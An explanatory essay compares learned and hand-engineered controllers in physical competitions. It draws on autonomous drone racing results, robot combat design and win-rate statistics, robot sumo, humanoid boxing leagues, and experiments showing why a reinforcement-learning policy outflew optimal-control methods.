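# When general learning agents beat hand-engineered specialists in physical adversarial competitions

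## What does it mean for a learning agent to beat an engineered specialist?

In physical robot competitions, machines compete against each other or against people. They fight in arenas, play soccer, race as drones and cars, and attempt courses that governments set. Builders can write a robot's behaviour by hand, as rules, equations and tuned settings, or have a program learn it from data and practice. Which approach wins in which contests matters to competitors and to anyone trying to forecast when machines could do physical harm with nobody in control of them.

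A drone race in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025 shows why the question needs care. An autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural network that flew it, which had three layers of 64 artificial neurons each. The network is tiny, with roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers by a count of its connections. It learned in simulation how to take a corner, without being told how.

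The network could only fly one model of drone around one course of square gates. The system could not detect other aircraft, and in a separate race with four drones on the track, it flew into one of them. So the result is a win for learning, but not for general-purpose AI.

### Learned or designed, general or narrow

People often treat two questions as one. The first is whether people wrote and tuned the system's behaviour or training produced it. The second is whether the system can do one task or many, including some that nobody trained it for. The answers can vary independently, and every combination has at least one example.

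| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A racing controller that an expert tunes at the track | Model predictive control, as a recipe for many machines |
| **Learned** | The Abu Dhabi drone's network | π0.7, a model that does many household tasks |

The racing controller comes from *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023), where it flew against a trained network. It follows a path through the gates as fast as it can. A human expert has to adjust its settings on the spot, because settings that are too aggressive make the drone hit gates and settings that are too cautious make it slow. The controller is an engineered specialist, a system whose behaviour for one task people mostly wrote or tuned. The Abu Dhabi network is a learned specialist because most of its behaviour came from training, but for one task and one machine.

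A generalist is a single trained system that performs many different tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works an espresso machine, folds laundry and follows instructions in kitchens that were not in its training data. The system has about five billion parameters, roughly 500,000 times as many as the drone's network.

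The designed-and-general cell is the awkward one. Model predictive control, explained below, works on many machines, given equations for how the machine moves and an objective function to minimise. But an engineer has to supply these afresh each time, so the generality belongs to the method and the engineer rather than to any single robot.

The line between learned and designed is also blurrier than a table makes it look. One of the Delft team's early networks learned to flip the motors between minimum and maximum power, which overheated them, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands. The smoother flying that followed was partly learned and partly designed, because the network found it through training, but under a penalty that people had chosen.

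In the table's terms, a general learning agent beats an engineered specialist only if the winner comes from the bottom right cell and the loser from the top left. The Abu Dhabi result doesn't meet this condition, because the winner came from the bottom left and the best-known losers were humans.

### The working vocabulary

A *policy* is the function that turns what a robot senses or estimates into its next action. A rule such as "if the gate is on the left, roll left" is a policy, even if it is a bad one. The Abu Dhabi network is also a policy. It converts 24 numbers, which describe the drone's motion and the positions of the next two gates, into four motor commands 500 times a second.

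*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Song and colleagues rewarded their simulated drone at each time step like this:

reward = (previous distance to the gate) − (current distance to the gate) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

A drone that closes from 8.0 metres to 7.7 metres earns 0.3, minus a small penalty for spinning. A crash subtracts 10, and finishing the race adds 10. At first the commands are nearly random and the drone crashes. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that scored better, and repeats this over many simulated flights. For the policy that Song and colleagues raced against people, training took ten minutes on an ordinary workstation.

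In *optimal control*, an engineer writes an explicit mathematical model of how the machine responds to each command and chooses a quantity to minimize. A computer then searches for the commands that minimize it. For a car that must stop at a line, that quantity might be the distance by which it misses plus a penalty for harsh braking. For a racing drone, it is time. Finding the fastest trajectory with the full equations of flight takes hours, so a planner has to do it before the race.

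*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a form of optimal control simplified enough for a computer to run in flight. The computer plans a short stretch ahead, carries out only the first command, checks where the machine has ended up, and plans again, many times a second. The hand-tuned racing controller in the table uses MPC. It penalizes plans in which the drone strays from a set path or spins, and rewards distance covered along the path. The expert has to choose, among other things, how much straying to accept for extra progress.

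All of these methods need reasonably accurate *state estimation*, which means working out a robot's position, speed and orientation from noisy sensors. The Abu Dhabi drone took 90 pictures a second and could calculate its position from the corners of a gate, because its software stored the gate's true size and location. Its accelerometer tracked movement between pictures with 1,000 readings a second, but small errors in such readings add up quickly. A Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool, combined the two sources, weighting each by its likely error.

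Practice on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so racing policies mostly learn in simulation. *Sim-to-real transfer* means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical machine, which is difficult because no simulator is completely accurate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives batteries as an example. Their voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the motors' torque. Few simulators include this effect, so a policy may command a turn that the real motors cannot produce. Song and colleagues had this problem in one of their five test runs, when the voltage of an old battery fell a long way and the drone flew slower laps, although it did finish.

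Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and on the real machine. Only the performance gap affects race results, and it can be small even with a crude simulator if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. Its size can also depend on the measure. For the Delft networks, simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real ones less well because the simulator left out the drone's vision errors.

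The usual way to get a tolerant policy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. At the start of each practice flight, the Delft simulator drew new values for parameters such as drag, thrust and motor response. For the team's most reliable network, it drew most of them from within 50% of the measured values. A policy that copes with all these variations has a fair chance of flying the real drone.

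Randomisation has limits. Engineers choose which parameters to vary, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even the automatic versions adapt only those parameters. In a 2018 experiment with a four-legged robot, reviewed in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), randomising the physics was not enough. The researchers first had to build a better model of the robot's actuators, the motors that drive its joints, and then randomise only what remained uncertain.

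### Three degrees of contest

Contests differ in how much an opponent can interfere. In a time trial, there is no opponent on the course. The main event in Abu Dhabi was a time trial in which each AI team had 15 minutes alone on the track and its fastest time counted. Nothing on the track reacts to the drone, so a simulator has to copy only the drone and the gates.

Racing an opponent on the same course adds a moving obstacle and a reason to change tactics. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 head-to-head races between Swift, an earlier autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, and three champion pilots. Swift lost 10 of them, four because of collisions with the other drone. It had no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a pilot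 with a clear lead could slow down and fly more cautiously.

Direct physical contact is harder still, because the opponent is trying to knock the robot over. Simulators handle both contact and human behavior badly, and a policy that wins time trials may not have been tested on either. Aljalbout and colleagues count contact between bodies as a key source of error, since real materials deform, stick and slip in ways that fast simulators simplify. Simulated people tend to be simple agents with fixed patterns of movement, which a policy can learn to exploit.

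### Five facts to establish before crediting a win to learning

1. Which parts came from training? In Abu Dhabi, training produced the network that picked out gates in the camera image and the network that commanded the motors. People wrote the line detector that located the gate corners, the geometry that turned corners into a position, and the Kalman filter. That makes the drone a hybrid system, one that joins learned parts to engineered parts. Swift was a hybrid too.

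2. Did both sides have the same hardware? A stronger motor also wins races. Swift and its opponents flew drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion, and even so the match was uneven in both directions. Swift had a delay of 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it used motion sensors that a pilot on the ground has no equivalent of. Its camera, on the other hand, refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs. Some fighting leagues deal with the hardware question by decree. All 32 teams in China's Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend (URKL) use the same humanoid, the T800 made by the company EngineAI, according to Zhang (2026), in *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*.

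3. What outside sensing did the rules allow? Motion-capture cameras around a room can track a drone much more precisely than the drone can track itself. Song and colleagues' policy beat three champions in 2022 with such a system feeding it. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons of that kind unfair, and used motion capture to gather training data but not to race. The Abu Dhabi organisers banned it at every stage. They also designed the drone and the track, and TU Delft rightly makes something of this, since in the Zurich races the researchers had controlled both.

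4. Was a person steering? Humanoid fights are murky on this point. At the first nationally broadcast event in China, in May 2025, the robots were teleoperated, meaning that people steered them from a distance, mostly with game-style controllers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*. EngineAI maintains that its robots chose their own moves in Shanghai in September 2026. Roboxing, an independent tracker of the sport, disputes that any league has yet shown a fully autonomous fight under match conditions. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, announced in November that two of its robots had fought with full autonomy, as reported in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). That is a company describing its own machines, and a refereed match would be better evidence.

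5. How many trials stand behind the result? Three heats decided the Abu Dhabi knockout, and in the final neither drone recorded a finishing time. The network that won the time trial finished five of its seven flights. If those flights count as independent trials, that fits a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%, on a standard 95% confidence interval. A slower, safer network from the same team made 43 flights and succeeded in 88.4% of them, which narrows the range to about 76% to 95%.

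### Why forecasters look at contests

Dangerous physical autonomy is the ability of a machine to pursue a harmful physical goal in an unprepared setting without a person steering it. The Abu Dhabi drone flew without a person steering it, but it didn't meet the rest of the definition, because its goal was a fast lap and its builders had given it a map of the gates. Forecasters still look at contests because they show publicly, with a score, what a machine can do against a rival or a clock. Contests also recur, so forecasters can measure the rate of change. According to Bahnam and colleagues, the top speed in the main academic drone race was 0.6 metres per second in 2016, and their own drone reached 28 metres per second in 2025.

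## Why do simple designs win in robot combat?

In robot combat, two machines try to disable each other in a closed arena. The best-known contests are BattleBots and the National Havoc Robot League (NHRL) in the United States, and Robot Wars in Britain. BattleBots robots weigh up to 250 pounds (113 kilograms), while NHRL has classes of 3, 12 and 30 pounds. BattleBots matches last three minutes. A robot that can no longer move loses by knockout. If both survive, judges score damage, control and aggression, according to *Final Project*, an MIT student's 2025 diary of building a combat robot.

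People drive almost all combat robots by remote control. In *MIT’s Combat Robotics Club wins the NHRL October Competition!*, Sawhney describes the task as building and driving a remote-controlled machine that can wreck its opponent and still work after three minutes. The software mostly relays the driver's commands, so a fight tests the robots' mechanical designs and their drivers.

### Energy, bite and the wedge

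The most destructive weapons are flywheels. A motor spends a few seconds spinning up a bar, disk or drum, and the weapon then delivers the stored energy in one blow, far faster than the motor could supply it. The stored energy is

E = ½ × I × ω²

Here ω is the angular speed in radians per second, and I is the moment of inertia, which grows with the weapon's mass and with the square of that mass's distance from the axis. Doubling either the angular speed or the mass's distance from the axis quadruples the energy.

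*Combat Robot Spinning Weapon Design*, a guide by the veteran American team Run Amok, compares weapons that weigh 4 kilograms, measure 300 millimetres across and spin at 2,000 revolutions per minute. A steel bar stores 710 joules, a solid aluminium disk 970 and a hollow drum 1,460. For comparison, the team estimates a home-run hit with a baseball bat at about 1,000 joules. It advises builders to store at least 60 joules per kilogram of robot, which comes to 6,800 joules for a BattleBots heavyweight.

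A weapon can be too big. One small motor in the guide brings the 300-millimetre disk to full speed in about 4.3 seconds. A thinner disk with the same mass and twice the diameter stores four times the energy, but the motor needs 17.8 seconds to spin it up, and an opponent who charges at the start will arrive long before that.

A weapon can also spin too fast. A tooth can only hit what has moved into its path since the previous tooth went by. Builders call this depth the bite:

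bite = closing speed ÷ (revolutions per second × number of teeth)

A spinning weapon with one tooth can turn twice as fast as one with two teeth and have the same bite, which is the distance the opponent can move in between teeth. Suppose a robot closes at 5 metres per second and its two-toothed weapon turns 150 times a second. A tooth passes 300 times a second, so the bite is at most 5 ÷ 300 metres, or about 17 millimetres, and averages about half that. Doubling the weapon's speed quadruples its energy but reduces the maximum bite to about 8 millimetres, and the weapon may just skitter across a hard surface. Removing one tooth brings the maximum back to 17 millimetres. Team Run Amok did this calculation for a builder who had made five blades for a one-pound robot. The best two-toothed blade stored 16 joules at 8,000 revolutions per minute, while the single-toothed blade could spin twice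 as fast with the same bite and stored 53 joules.

The formula also includes closing speed, which depends on the driver. Even an excellent weapon gets only a shallow bite if the driver approaches slowly.

The direction of spin matters too. A vertical spinner strikes upwards, and the magazine Make: points out that the reaction pushes the attacker down into the floor, where its wheels keep their grip. A horizontal spinner's blow shoves both robots sideways. But a spinning mass resists any change in the direction of its axis, so if the driver turns sharply with a vertical weapon at full speed, one wheel lifts off the floor.

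A wedge can control where and how two robots touch without complex machinery. When they meet head on, the robot with the lower front edge slides underneath and takes the weight off the other's wheels. Those wheels lose their grip, so the driver can't push or steer. A smooth, hard slope also gives a spinning weapon's tooth nothing to catch. Vertical spinners often have a wedge or a pair of forks in front to make the opponent ride up. This exposes the bottom edge of its chassis, which the weapon can catch even if its tooth reaches only slightly past the edge.

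### What has won, and under which rules

A dominant design is a physical layout that wins so often under given rules that most competitors adopt it. Team Run Amok's *List of Major Combat Robotics Tournament Winners* names the champions, and sorting the heavyweights by design gives this count:

| Contest | Titles | Winning designs |
|---|---|---|
| BattleBots, 1999–2002 | 7 | Lifters 6, spinner 1 |
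| Robot Wars (UK), 1997–2017 | 10 | Flippers 4, spinners 2, one each for a wedge, a lifter, a crusher and a rammer |
| RoboGames (US), 2004–2018 | 14 | Wedges and lifting wedges 12, spinners 2 |
| BattleBots, 2015–2023 | 7 | Vertical spinners 4, one each for a horizontal spinner, jaws and a saw on an arm |

Lifters get under an opponent and raise it, while flippers throw it, usually with compressed gas. Two robots, Original Sin and Sewer Snake, won all 12 RoboGames wedge titles. Both were essentially strong, fast boxes with a slope at the front.

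The rules explain a good part of the difference between the last two rows. RoboGames let plain wedges compete, while the revived BattleBots required an active weapon, meaning one that works independently of the wheels. Original Sin won RoboGames in 2016, 2017 and 2018, while spinners won BattleBots in 2016 and 2018. The entrants also differed, so this isn't a clean experiment, but builders clearly responded to what the organisers rewarded. Bite Force won BattleBots with jaws in 2015. Its team later replaced the jaws with a vertical spinner, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes, and won again in 2018 and 2019.

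NHRL's open rules require every robot to have an active weapon, and builders who fit a token one just to pass inspection risk disqualification (NHRL, 2025). According to NHRL's *Common Robot Types*, a wedge can't be the main robot, but many teams send in a small one to pin the opponent while a bigger partner attacks. The league also doubles the weight limit for walking robots, which suggests that legs don't do well against wheels.

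Under rules like these, designs converge. NDSU (2026) reports that a student team from North Dakota State University fought with vertical spinners and drums in May 2026, and that its two best robots reached the quarterfinals. A drum is much like a vertical spinner, but its weapon is wider and has a smaller radius.

Championship titles reflect only the best robots. Lifetime records are more relevant to ordinary builders, and Team Run Amok (2016) compared them in two weight classes. Among 3-pound robots, the average spinner had won 39% of its fights and the average wedge 65%. Among 30-pound robots, the figures were 35% and 50%. The team had found the same pattern ten years earlier. But the top-ranked robot in both classes was a spinner, so the team advised building a wedge to win matches and a spinner to win tournaments, given enough money and experience.

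These averages exaggerate the wedge's advantage because they give a robot with two fights as much weight as one with fifty. Five of the 19 spinners in the 3-pound sample had never won, but they had only nine fights between them. If every fight counts equally, the listed spinners won 54% of their fights and the listed non-spinners 62%, a gap of 8 points instead of 17. In the 30-pound class, the same recount shrinks the gap only from 14 points to 11. Spinners seem harder to build well, and the failures lower their average.

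### Do the designs beat each other in a cycle?

Fans often compare robot combat to rock, paper, scissors, and the comparison partly holds. A hard wedge blunts a spinner that lacks bite. According to Make: magazine, a vertical disk is vulnerable to a horizontal spinner, so teams switch between disks and bars depending on the opponent. An overhead horizontal blade passes over a robot that is low enough. NHRL lets teams swap whole weapon modules between fights, including a vertical spinner for a horizontal one, which would be of little use if one layout were best against every opponent.

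In three successive Robot Wars finals in 2016 and 2017, a flipper faced the horizontal spinner Carbide, and the flipper won two of them. This suggests that the two designs were well matched. NHRL's 30-pound ranking in mid-2026 was also mixed. The top robot, KaZaA Lite, had only 11 knockouts in its 35 wins, while second-placed ARES had 22 in 27, according to NHRL's *Stats:All-Time-30lb*.

Long winning streaks do happen, though a strict cycle would make them rare. NHRL's *Silent Spring* describes a 3-pound robot that won 17 fights in a row between December 2018 and January 2020. Its modular design let its builder adapt it, which may partly explain the streak. Mash (2023), in *Does Weapon Type Affect a BattleBot's Performance?*, found no statistically significant effect of weapon type on wins in the 2021 BattleBots season, as long as the weapon could still score knockouts. But each robot fights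 only a few times a season, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

A proper test would need each design's record against every other design, which the win rates above don't show. Most likely, matchups are partly cyclic, and good construction and driving often matter more than the matchup.

### Attempts at autonomy

BattleBots has allowed automation. "Autonomy is really hard so basically nothing is against the rules right now," said Zoe Stephenson, who built a robot called Chomp, in the 2018 Gizmodo article *The Future of BattleBots Is Smarter, More Vicious*. Chomp used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a small computer that worked out when to swing its hammer. A person still drove the robot. Before a 2016 fight against Bite Force, the team tuned the system to aim for a particular chain on that robot. The hammer hit the chain, and Chomp won.

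For the 2018 season, Stephenson's team added an overhead camera and printed markers to track Chomp's position, as a step towards autonomous driving. People drove every BattleBots champion from 2018 to 2023, despite Gizmodo's prediction that robots like Chomp would soon easily beat remote-controlled champions.

NHRL encourages autonomy by exempting computers and sensors from the weight limit if they serve only autonomous functions and a person can still switch the robot on and off by radio. Weight is therefore not much of an obstacle to autonomy there.

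In the open-source project *Auto Battlebot*, Woz4tetra describes moving the computer off the robot and into a handheld unit, which watches the arena through a stereo camera and sends commands through an ordinary hobby transmitter. The system is a hybrid in which trained networks find the robots in the picture and hand-written code steers in pursuit. The delay from camera to motor is under 60 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for the expert pilots in the Zurich drone races. At 5 metres per second, an opponent covers 30 centimetres in 60 milliseconds and 1.1 metres in 220. That could be a large advantage, especially since Woz4tetra thinks driving skill often decides fights between equally robust robots, but the project has no fight results yet. The student team ORBITRON has a similar aim. Its software uses four pairs of stereo cameras to predict where an opponent will go and corner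 it. The team has also built a prototype that watches from a drone overhead.

A much simpler robot did reach a competition. Aduroja (2026), in *The Machinations and Ethics of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Melty-Brain Combat Robots*, built a 3-pound machine whose whole body spins as the weapon. The autonomous program has three states and no learning:

1. Turn slowly until an infrared sensor detects something within 30 centimetres.
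2. Drive straight at it.
3. At 3.8 centimetres, spin at full power for three seconds, then start again.

Even a program this short can contain an error. The highest reading that the circuit board can register converts to 4.8 centimetres, so the code as printed cannot detect when the robot is close enough to attack. The robot would attack if the signal almost vanished, because the code converts that reading to 2 centimetres. The problems that Aduroja reports from the National Robotics Challenge in Ohio were mechanical. A badly balanced axle system wore out the tyres, and drive faults cut the robot's capacity by over 40%, neither of which better software would have fixed.

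### Robot sumo

In robot sumo, two robots, normally fully autonomous, try to push each other out of a round ring. A typical program resembles Aduroja's. If a sensor on the underside detects the white line at the ring's edge, the robot backs away and turns. If a distance sensor detects the opponent, the robot drives at it. Otherwise, it keeps searching. Such programs work well because the ring contains only one opponent and one line, and the right response to each is nearly always the same.

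Once both robots can find each other, grip and speed decide much of the match. Friction limits a robot's push to roughly the coefficient of friction times the force pressing the robot onto the floor. A 3-kilogram robot weighs about 29 newtons, so with a coefficient of 1 it can push with at most 29 newtons. For steel rings, builders add magnets to their robots where the rules permit. A magnetic pull of 260 newtons would raise the maximum push tenfold without any change to the program. Low front blades matter in sumo for the same reason as in the arena.

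Sumo shows that a machine can fight without a driver when the setting is simple enough. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could do so in a BattleBots arena, where the robot must choose its angle of attack, avoid hazards and cope with damage.

### Humanoid boxing

In May 2025 Unitree streamed a fighting tournament between four of its G1 humanoid robots, which are about 1.3 metres tall. The robots followed human operators and briefly performed some pre-programmed actions, according to Popular Science's *In world’s first humanoid boxing match, gloating robot face plants* (2025). The winner, AI Strategist, tripped over a fallen rival's head in the semifinal and landed on its face, then knocked down its opponent in all three rounds of the final. Learning probably had some part in how the robots moved, since Unitree says it trains them with motion capture, but people were choosing what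 they did.

In July 2026, a kick left one robot's head hanging loose on the opening night of EngineAI's Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend in Shenzhen (Common Dreams, *Humanoid MMA Fight in China Ends With Decapitation*, 2026). It is unclear how much people steered the robots that night. The fights that EngineAI and Unitree describe as autonomous came later that year. None of these events matched a humanoid against a spinner or a wedge, so they don't show how a trained humanoid would do against a simple machine built for fighting.

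### How much does the hardware settle?

Robot combat provides little evidence about learning, because hardly any learned controllers have entered. Wedges and spinners won their titles against other teleoperated machines, which is no evidence that a trained policy would lose. The lack of autonomous champions is weak evidence too, since few teams have tried and most of those were hobbyists or students with small budgets.

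The record does show that the hardware sets limits before the fight begins. The weapon from the earlier example, with two teeth and 150 revolutions a second, has a maximum bite of 17 millimetres at 5 metres per second, whoever or whatever is driving. In principle, perfect timing could get the full 17 every time instead of the average 8. But a tooth passes every 3.3 milliseconds, so 18 go by during the 60-millisecond delay of a fast automatic system. The controller would have to predict the moment of contact to within a fraction of the time between teeth, against an opponent who is also moving. The controller has far more room to improve the approach, by charging faster, turning sooner and keeping its weapon pointed at the other robot.

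The results don't show how much of a robot's success is due to its hardware, because the same people design, build and often drive it. Paul Ventimiglia won BattleBots titles with jaws in one year and a spinner in others, which suggests that a good team matters as well as a good layout. The choice of body also helped in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest won by a robot that could roll on wheels.

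Separating these effects requires keeping the machine the same, as some drone races have done, and changing who controls it. In robot combat, several drivers and an autonomous program would take turns controlling the same few robots. Keeping each robot in its original condition would probably be the hard part, since a solid hit from a spinner damages the hardware.

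## Why did reinforcement learning beat optimal control in drone flight?

In drone racing, unlike robot combat, researchers can fly the same drone around the same course and change only the controller. Song and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that their RL policy was faster and more reliable on the real drone than two leading optimal-control methods. After two further tests to find out why, they concluded that RL had won because it optimized a better objective. When both methods optimized the same objective, RL performed worse. Later work mostly supports this conclusion, but also shows that optimal control can use better objectives and come close to RL's lap times.

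### The experiment

Drone Racing League pilot Gabriel Kocher designed the seven-gate track. It is called Split-S after its hardest manoeuvre, in which the drone flies through one gate and immediately dives through another directly below. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position 400 times a second, so errors in vision did not affect the results.

The team tested each controller on three versions of the drone: a nominal simulation with simple rigid-body physics, a realistic simulation that added a detailed calculation of the air forces on the propeller blades, and the physical drone. The team built every controller on the nominal model, so the other two versions tested how well each controller coped with forces missing from that model. In simulation, each controller started from 50 random positions with a 40-millisecond delay. Even in the nominal tests, the team varied thrust and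 drag to imitate a sagging battery and unknown air resistance.

The first competing method, trajectory tracking, plans the fastest possible lap in advance and then uses MPC to follow it. The planner, from *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza, 2021), minimises total flight time within each rotor's thrust limit. It has to choose the route and the time of passing each gate together, so it gives each gate a variable that starts at 1, can drop to 0 only when the drone is close to that gate, and must reach 0 by the end of the flight.

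The second rival, contouring control, is the hand-tuned racing controller described earlier. It follows a path without fixed timing. *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) explains that a computer can generate the path in milliseconds by treating the drone as a point with limited acceleration. MPC then sets the drone's speed along the path during flight.

| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
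|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the nominal model, faster controllers were less reliable. RL was the fastest only when the physics differed from the model. On the physical drone, trajectory tracking crashed right after launch. Contouring control did better on the physical drone than in the realistic simulator, perhaps because an expert tuned it at the track, which was not done for the RL policy.

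### The three objectives

The trajectory-tracking controller minimises this cost:

J = sum over k from 0 to N of [ ‖x(k) − x_ref(k)‖²_Q + ‖u(k) − u_ref(k)‖²_R ]

The index k counts the time steps that the controller looks ahead, up to N. The drone's state, x(k), includes its position, velocity and orientation, and x_ref(k) is the planned state at that step. The commands are u(k), and the planned commands are u_ref(k). The squared double bars measure the size of each difference, and the matrices Q and R weight each kind of error. J includes neither the gates nor the lap time.

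Contouring control replaces the timetable with a reward for progress:

J = sum over k from 0 to N of [ ‖e(k)‖_Q + ‖ω(k)‖_R ] − ρ × θ(N)

The error e(k) is the drone's distance from the path, ω(k) is its rate of rotation, and θ(N) is the distance it covers along the path within the look-ahead. The weight ρ is one of the settings the expert tunes.

The RL policy maximises the gate progress reward described earlier, with no path to follow. At each step, this reward is how much closer the drone gets to the next gate, minus a small penalty for spinning.

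This reward also differs slightly from lap time. If you add it up over the approach to one gate, the intermediate distances cancel, so a drone that starts 8 metres away and flies through the centre earns 8, minus the spin penalty, however long it takes. Flying faster still increases the total reward because training flights have a limited length and later rewards count for less. The reward also encourages the drone to fly towards the centre of each gate, since a drone that passes half a metre from the centre misses the reward for the last half metre.

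That pull towards the gate centres can make laps slower. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same reward on a small figure-eight course. Their fastest policy took 1.6 seconds per lap in simulation, while they calculated an ideal lap of 1.07 seconds, ignoring drag. Forcing the ideal lap through the gate centres raised it to 1.53 seconds, which accounts for most of the gap. So Song and colleagues' objective is better mainly because it is robust, and a time-optimal plan is still faster when the model is perfect.

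### Two tests of the cause

Reinforcement learning (RL) did not win by being a better optimiser, meaning one that finds better commands for a given objective. Song and colleagues trained an RL policy to follow the same time-optimal plan as model predictive control (MPC), with the same cost function and weights, until it stopped improving. On both simulated drones, the policy followed the plan less closely than MPC did. It still flew through every gate of the nominal course in 4.9 seconds, but both controllers failed on the realistic model, so using RL to follow the plan did not make the plan safe.

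In the second test, the team kept the RL algorithm and changed the objective. They trained one policy to follow the plan and another to make progress towards the next gate, both without domain randomisation. Both flew well on the nominal model. On the realistic one, the plan-following policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. Since the learning algorithm was the same, the objective best explains the difference.

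The two tests cover three of the four combinations of method and objective, leaving out MPC with gate progress. Standard MPC solvers need smooth objectives, and gate progress jumps whenever the target switches to the next gate. The effects of objective and optimiser are therefore not entirely separate. RL did worse on the shared objective, but the team could use the better one because RL optimises by trial and error before the flight.

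### What the split between planning and control throws away

A planner that runs before take-off can account for the gates and lap time, but it can't respond to a gust or a weak battery. The tracking controller can respond, but only by steering the drone back to the plan. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second falls 0.2 seconds behind schedule, its planned position is 4 metres ahead. If there is a gate on a bend in between, the controller may minimise J by cutting the corner and hitting the gate, because J contains no penalty for a collision.

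A gate-progress policy flies to the next gate from wherever the drone is, without having to catch up with a schedule. After a late or wide approach, there are usually many ways to get through the gate, but a plan contains only one. Contouring control recovers some of this freedom by dropping the schedule, but it still penalises the drone for leaving the path.

The difference between the two objectives shows up in the value function, which estimates how well a controller will do from each position. Song and colleagues placed a simulated drone in front of the third gate and varied its position. With the trajectory-tracking objective, the value was high near the planned position and fell with distance from it. With the gate-progress objective, the value was high near the best route through the gate and low near the gate's edges, where a crash was likely.

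RL also benefits from doing its heavy computation in advance. Training can take whole laps into account, whereas MPC is limited to a short horizon by the amount of computation it must do in flight, according to *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025).

### Why the fastest plan leaves nothing for corrections

A quadrotor uses the same four rotors to accelerate and to turn. Its total thrust is the sum of the rotors' thrusts, and its turning force depends on the differences between them. Foehn and colleagues' planner handles this trade-off correctly for the drone in its model, but its plan runs the rotors at their limits for much of the lap.

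Suppose each of a drone's four rotors can produce 10 newtons and the plan requires all 40. A gust tips the drone, and righting it takes 8 newtons more from the left pair than from the right. The left pair is already at its maximum, so the right pair has to drop by 8, which leaves 32 newtons, a fifth less than the plan requires. The drone straightens up but falls behind, and the controller then needs more thrust to catch up. If the plan had used only 8 newtons per rotor, the left rotors could have risen to 10 each and the right rotors dropped to 6 each, with the total unchanged at 32.

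*Efficient and Robust Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to plan with a thrust limit slightly below the real one. This keeps some thrust in reserve in case something goes wrong, but it slows the drone throughout the lap. An RL policy can use full throttle and ease off when it needs to turn, because it doesn't have to follow a timed trajectory. In separate flights with a more powerful drone, Song and colleagues' policy reached full throttle and completed all 15 laps.

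### What domain randomisation added

Song and colleagues randomised the quantities they found hard to measure, mainly drag and the thrust that each command produces. In their second test, the gate-progress policy could handle the realistic simulator without this randomisation, but real drones leave less room for error.

Ferede and colleagues trained networks with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% random variation in the drone's parameters and flew them on two real drones of different sizes. Some variation was essential, but too much made the drone slow. Without variation, the network for the larger drone passed about 60 gates in 12 seconds of simulated flight, but only 8 to 13 gates in reality. It passed 46 or 47 with 10% variation, 48 or 49 with 20%, and 41 or 42 with 30%.

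So a good objective was not enough to make a policy work on a real drone. Part of the reason may be that Ferede and colleagues' networks command the motors directly. Song and colleagues' policy commanded overall thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller handled the motors, which narrows the gap between simulation and reality. Song and colleagues had also measured their drone carefully and included its delay in the simulator.

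Wider randomisation also made networks somewhat more general. Ferede and colleagues trained one network on parameter ranges that covered both drones. It passed 46 gates with the larger drone, about as many as the specialised networks, but only 31 with the smaller one, against 38 or 39 for the best specialised network. In simulation, networks trained for one drone crashed nearly every time when flying the other. The shared network could still only race, and it had trained on a single course.

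### Were the rivals at their best?

Optimal control could already fly the Split-S track reliably at lower speeds. With a reduced thrust limit, Foehn and colleagues' method had completed laps in 6.12 seconds with a 100% success rate, 14% slower than RL's 5.35 seconds. Contouring control with more cautious settings had averaged 5.8 seconds, 8% slower than RL. The 2023 result is therefore about the trade-off between speed and safety. A team that only needed to finish would have done better with the 6.12-second controller than with the RL policy, which failed 15% of the time.

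Another worry is that RL training automatically optimises a policy for its task, while people often tune the rival controller by hand. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in several earlier comparisons. It compared RL in simulation with a geometric controller, a fixed formula that turns errors in position and orientation into thrust and torque. Both had the same objective, the same practice tasks and the same preview of the path. The average position error was 12 centimetres for RL and 16 for the geometric controller, a smaller gap than earlier work had suggested. The geometric controller settled closer to its target, but RL recovered faster from large errors. When a simulated drone had 0.79 seconds to catch a ball, RL succeeded 65% of the time and the geometric controller 30%. With two seconds, both succeeded almost every time. Racing demands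 a lot of fast recovery, so I expect some of RL's advantage there would survive a fair comparison.

In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) tested the tuning explanation on the same Split-S track. They used an automatic search to tune the old contouring controller, which then averaged 5.67 seconds on the physical drone with a success rate of 59%, so hand tuning had evidently not been the main problem.

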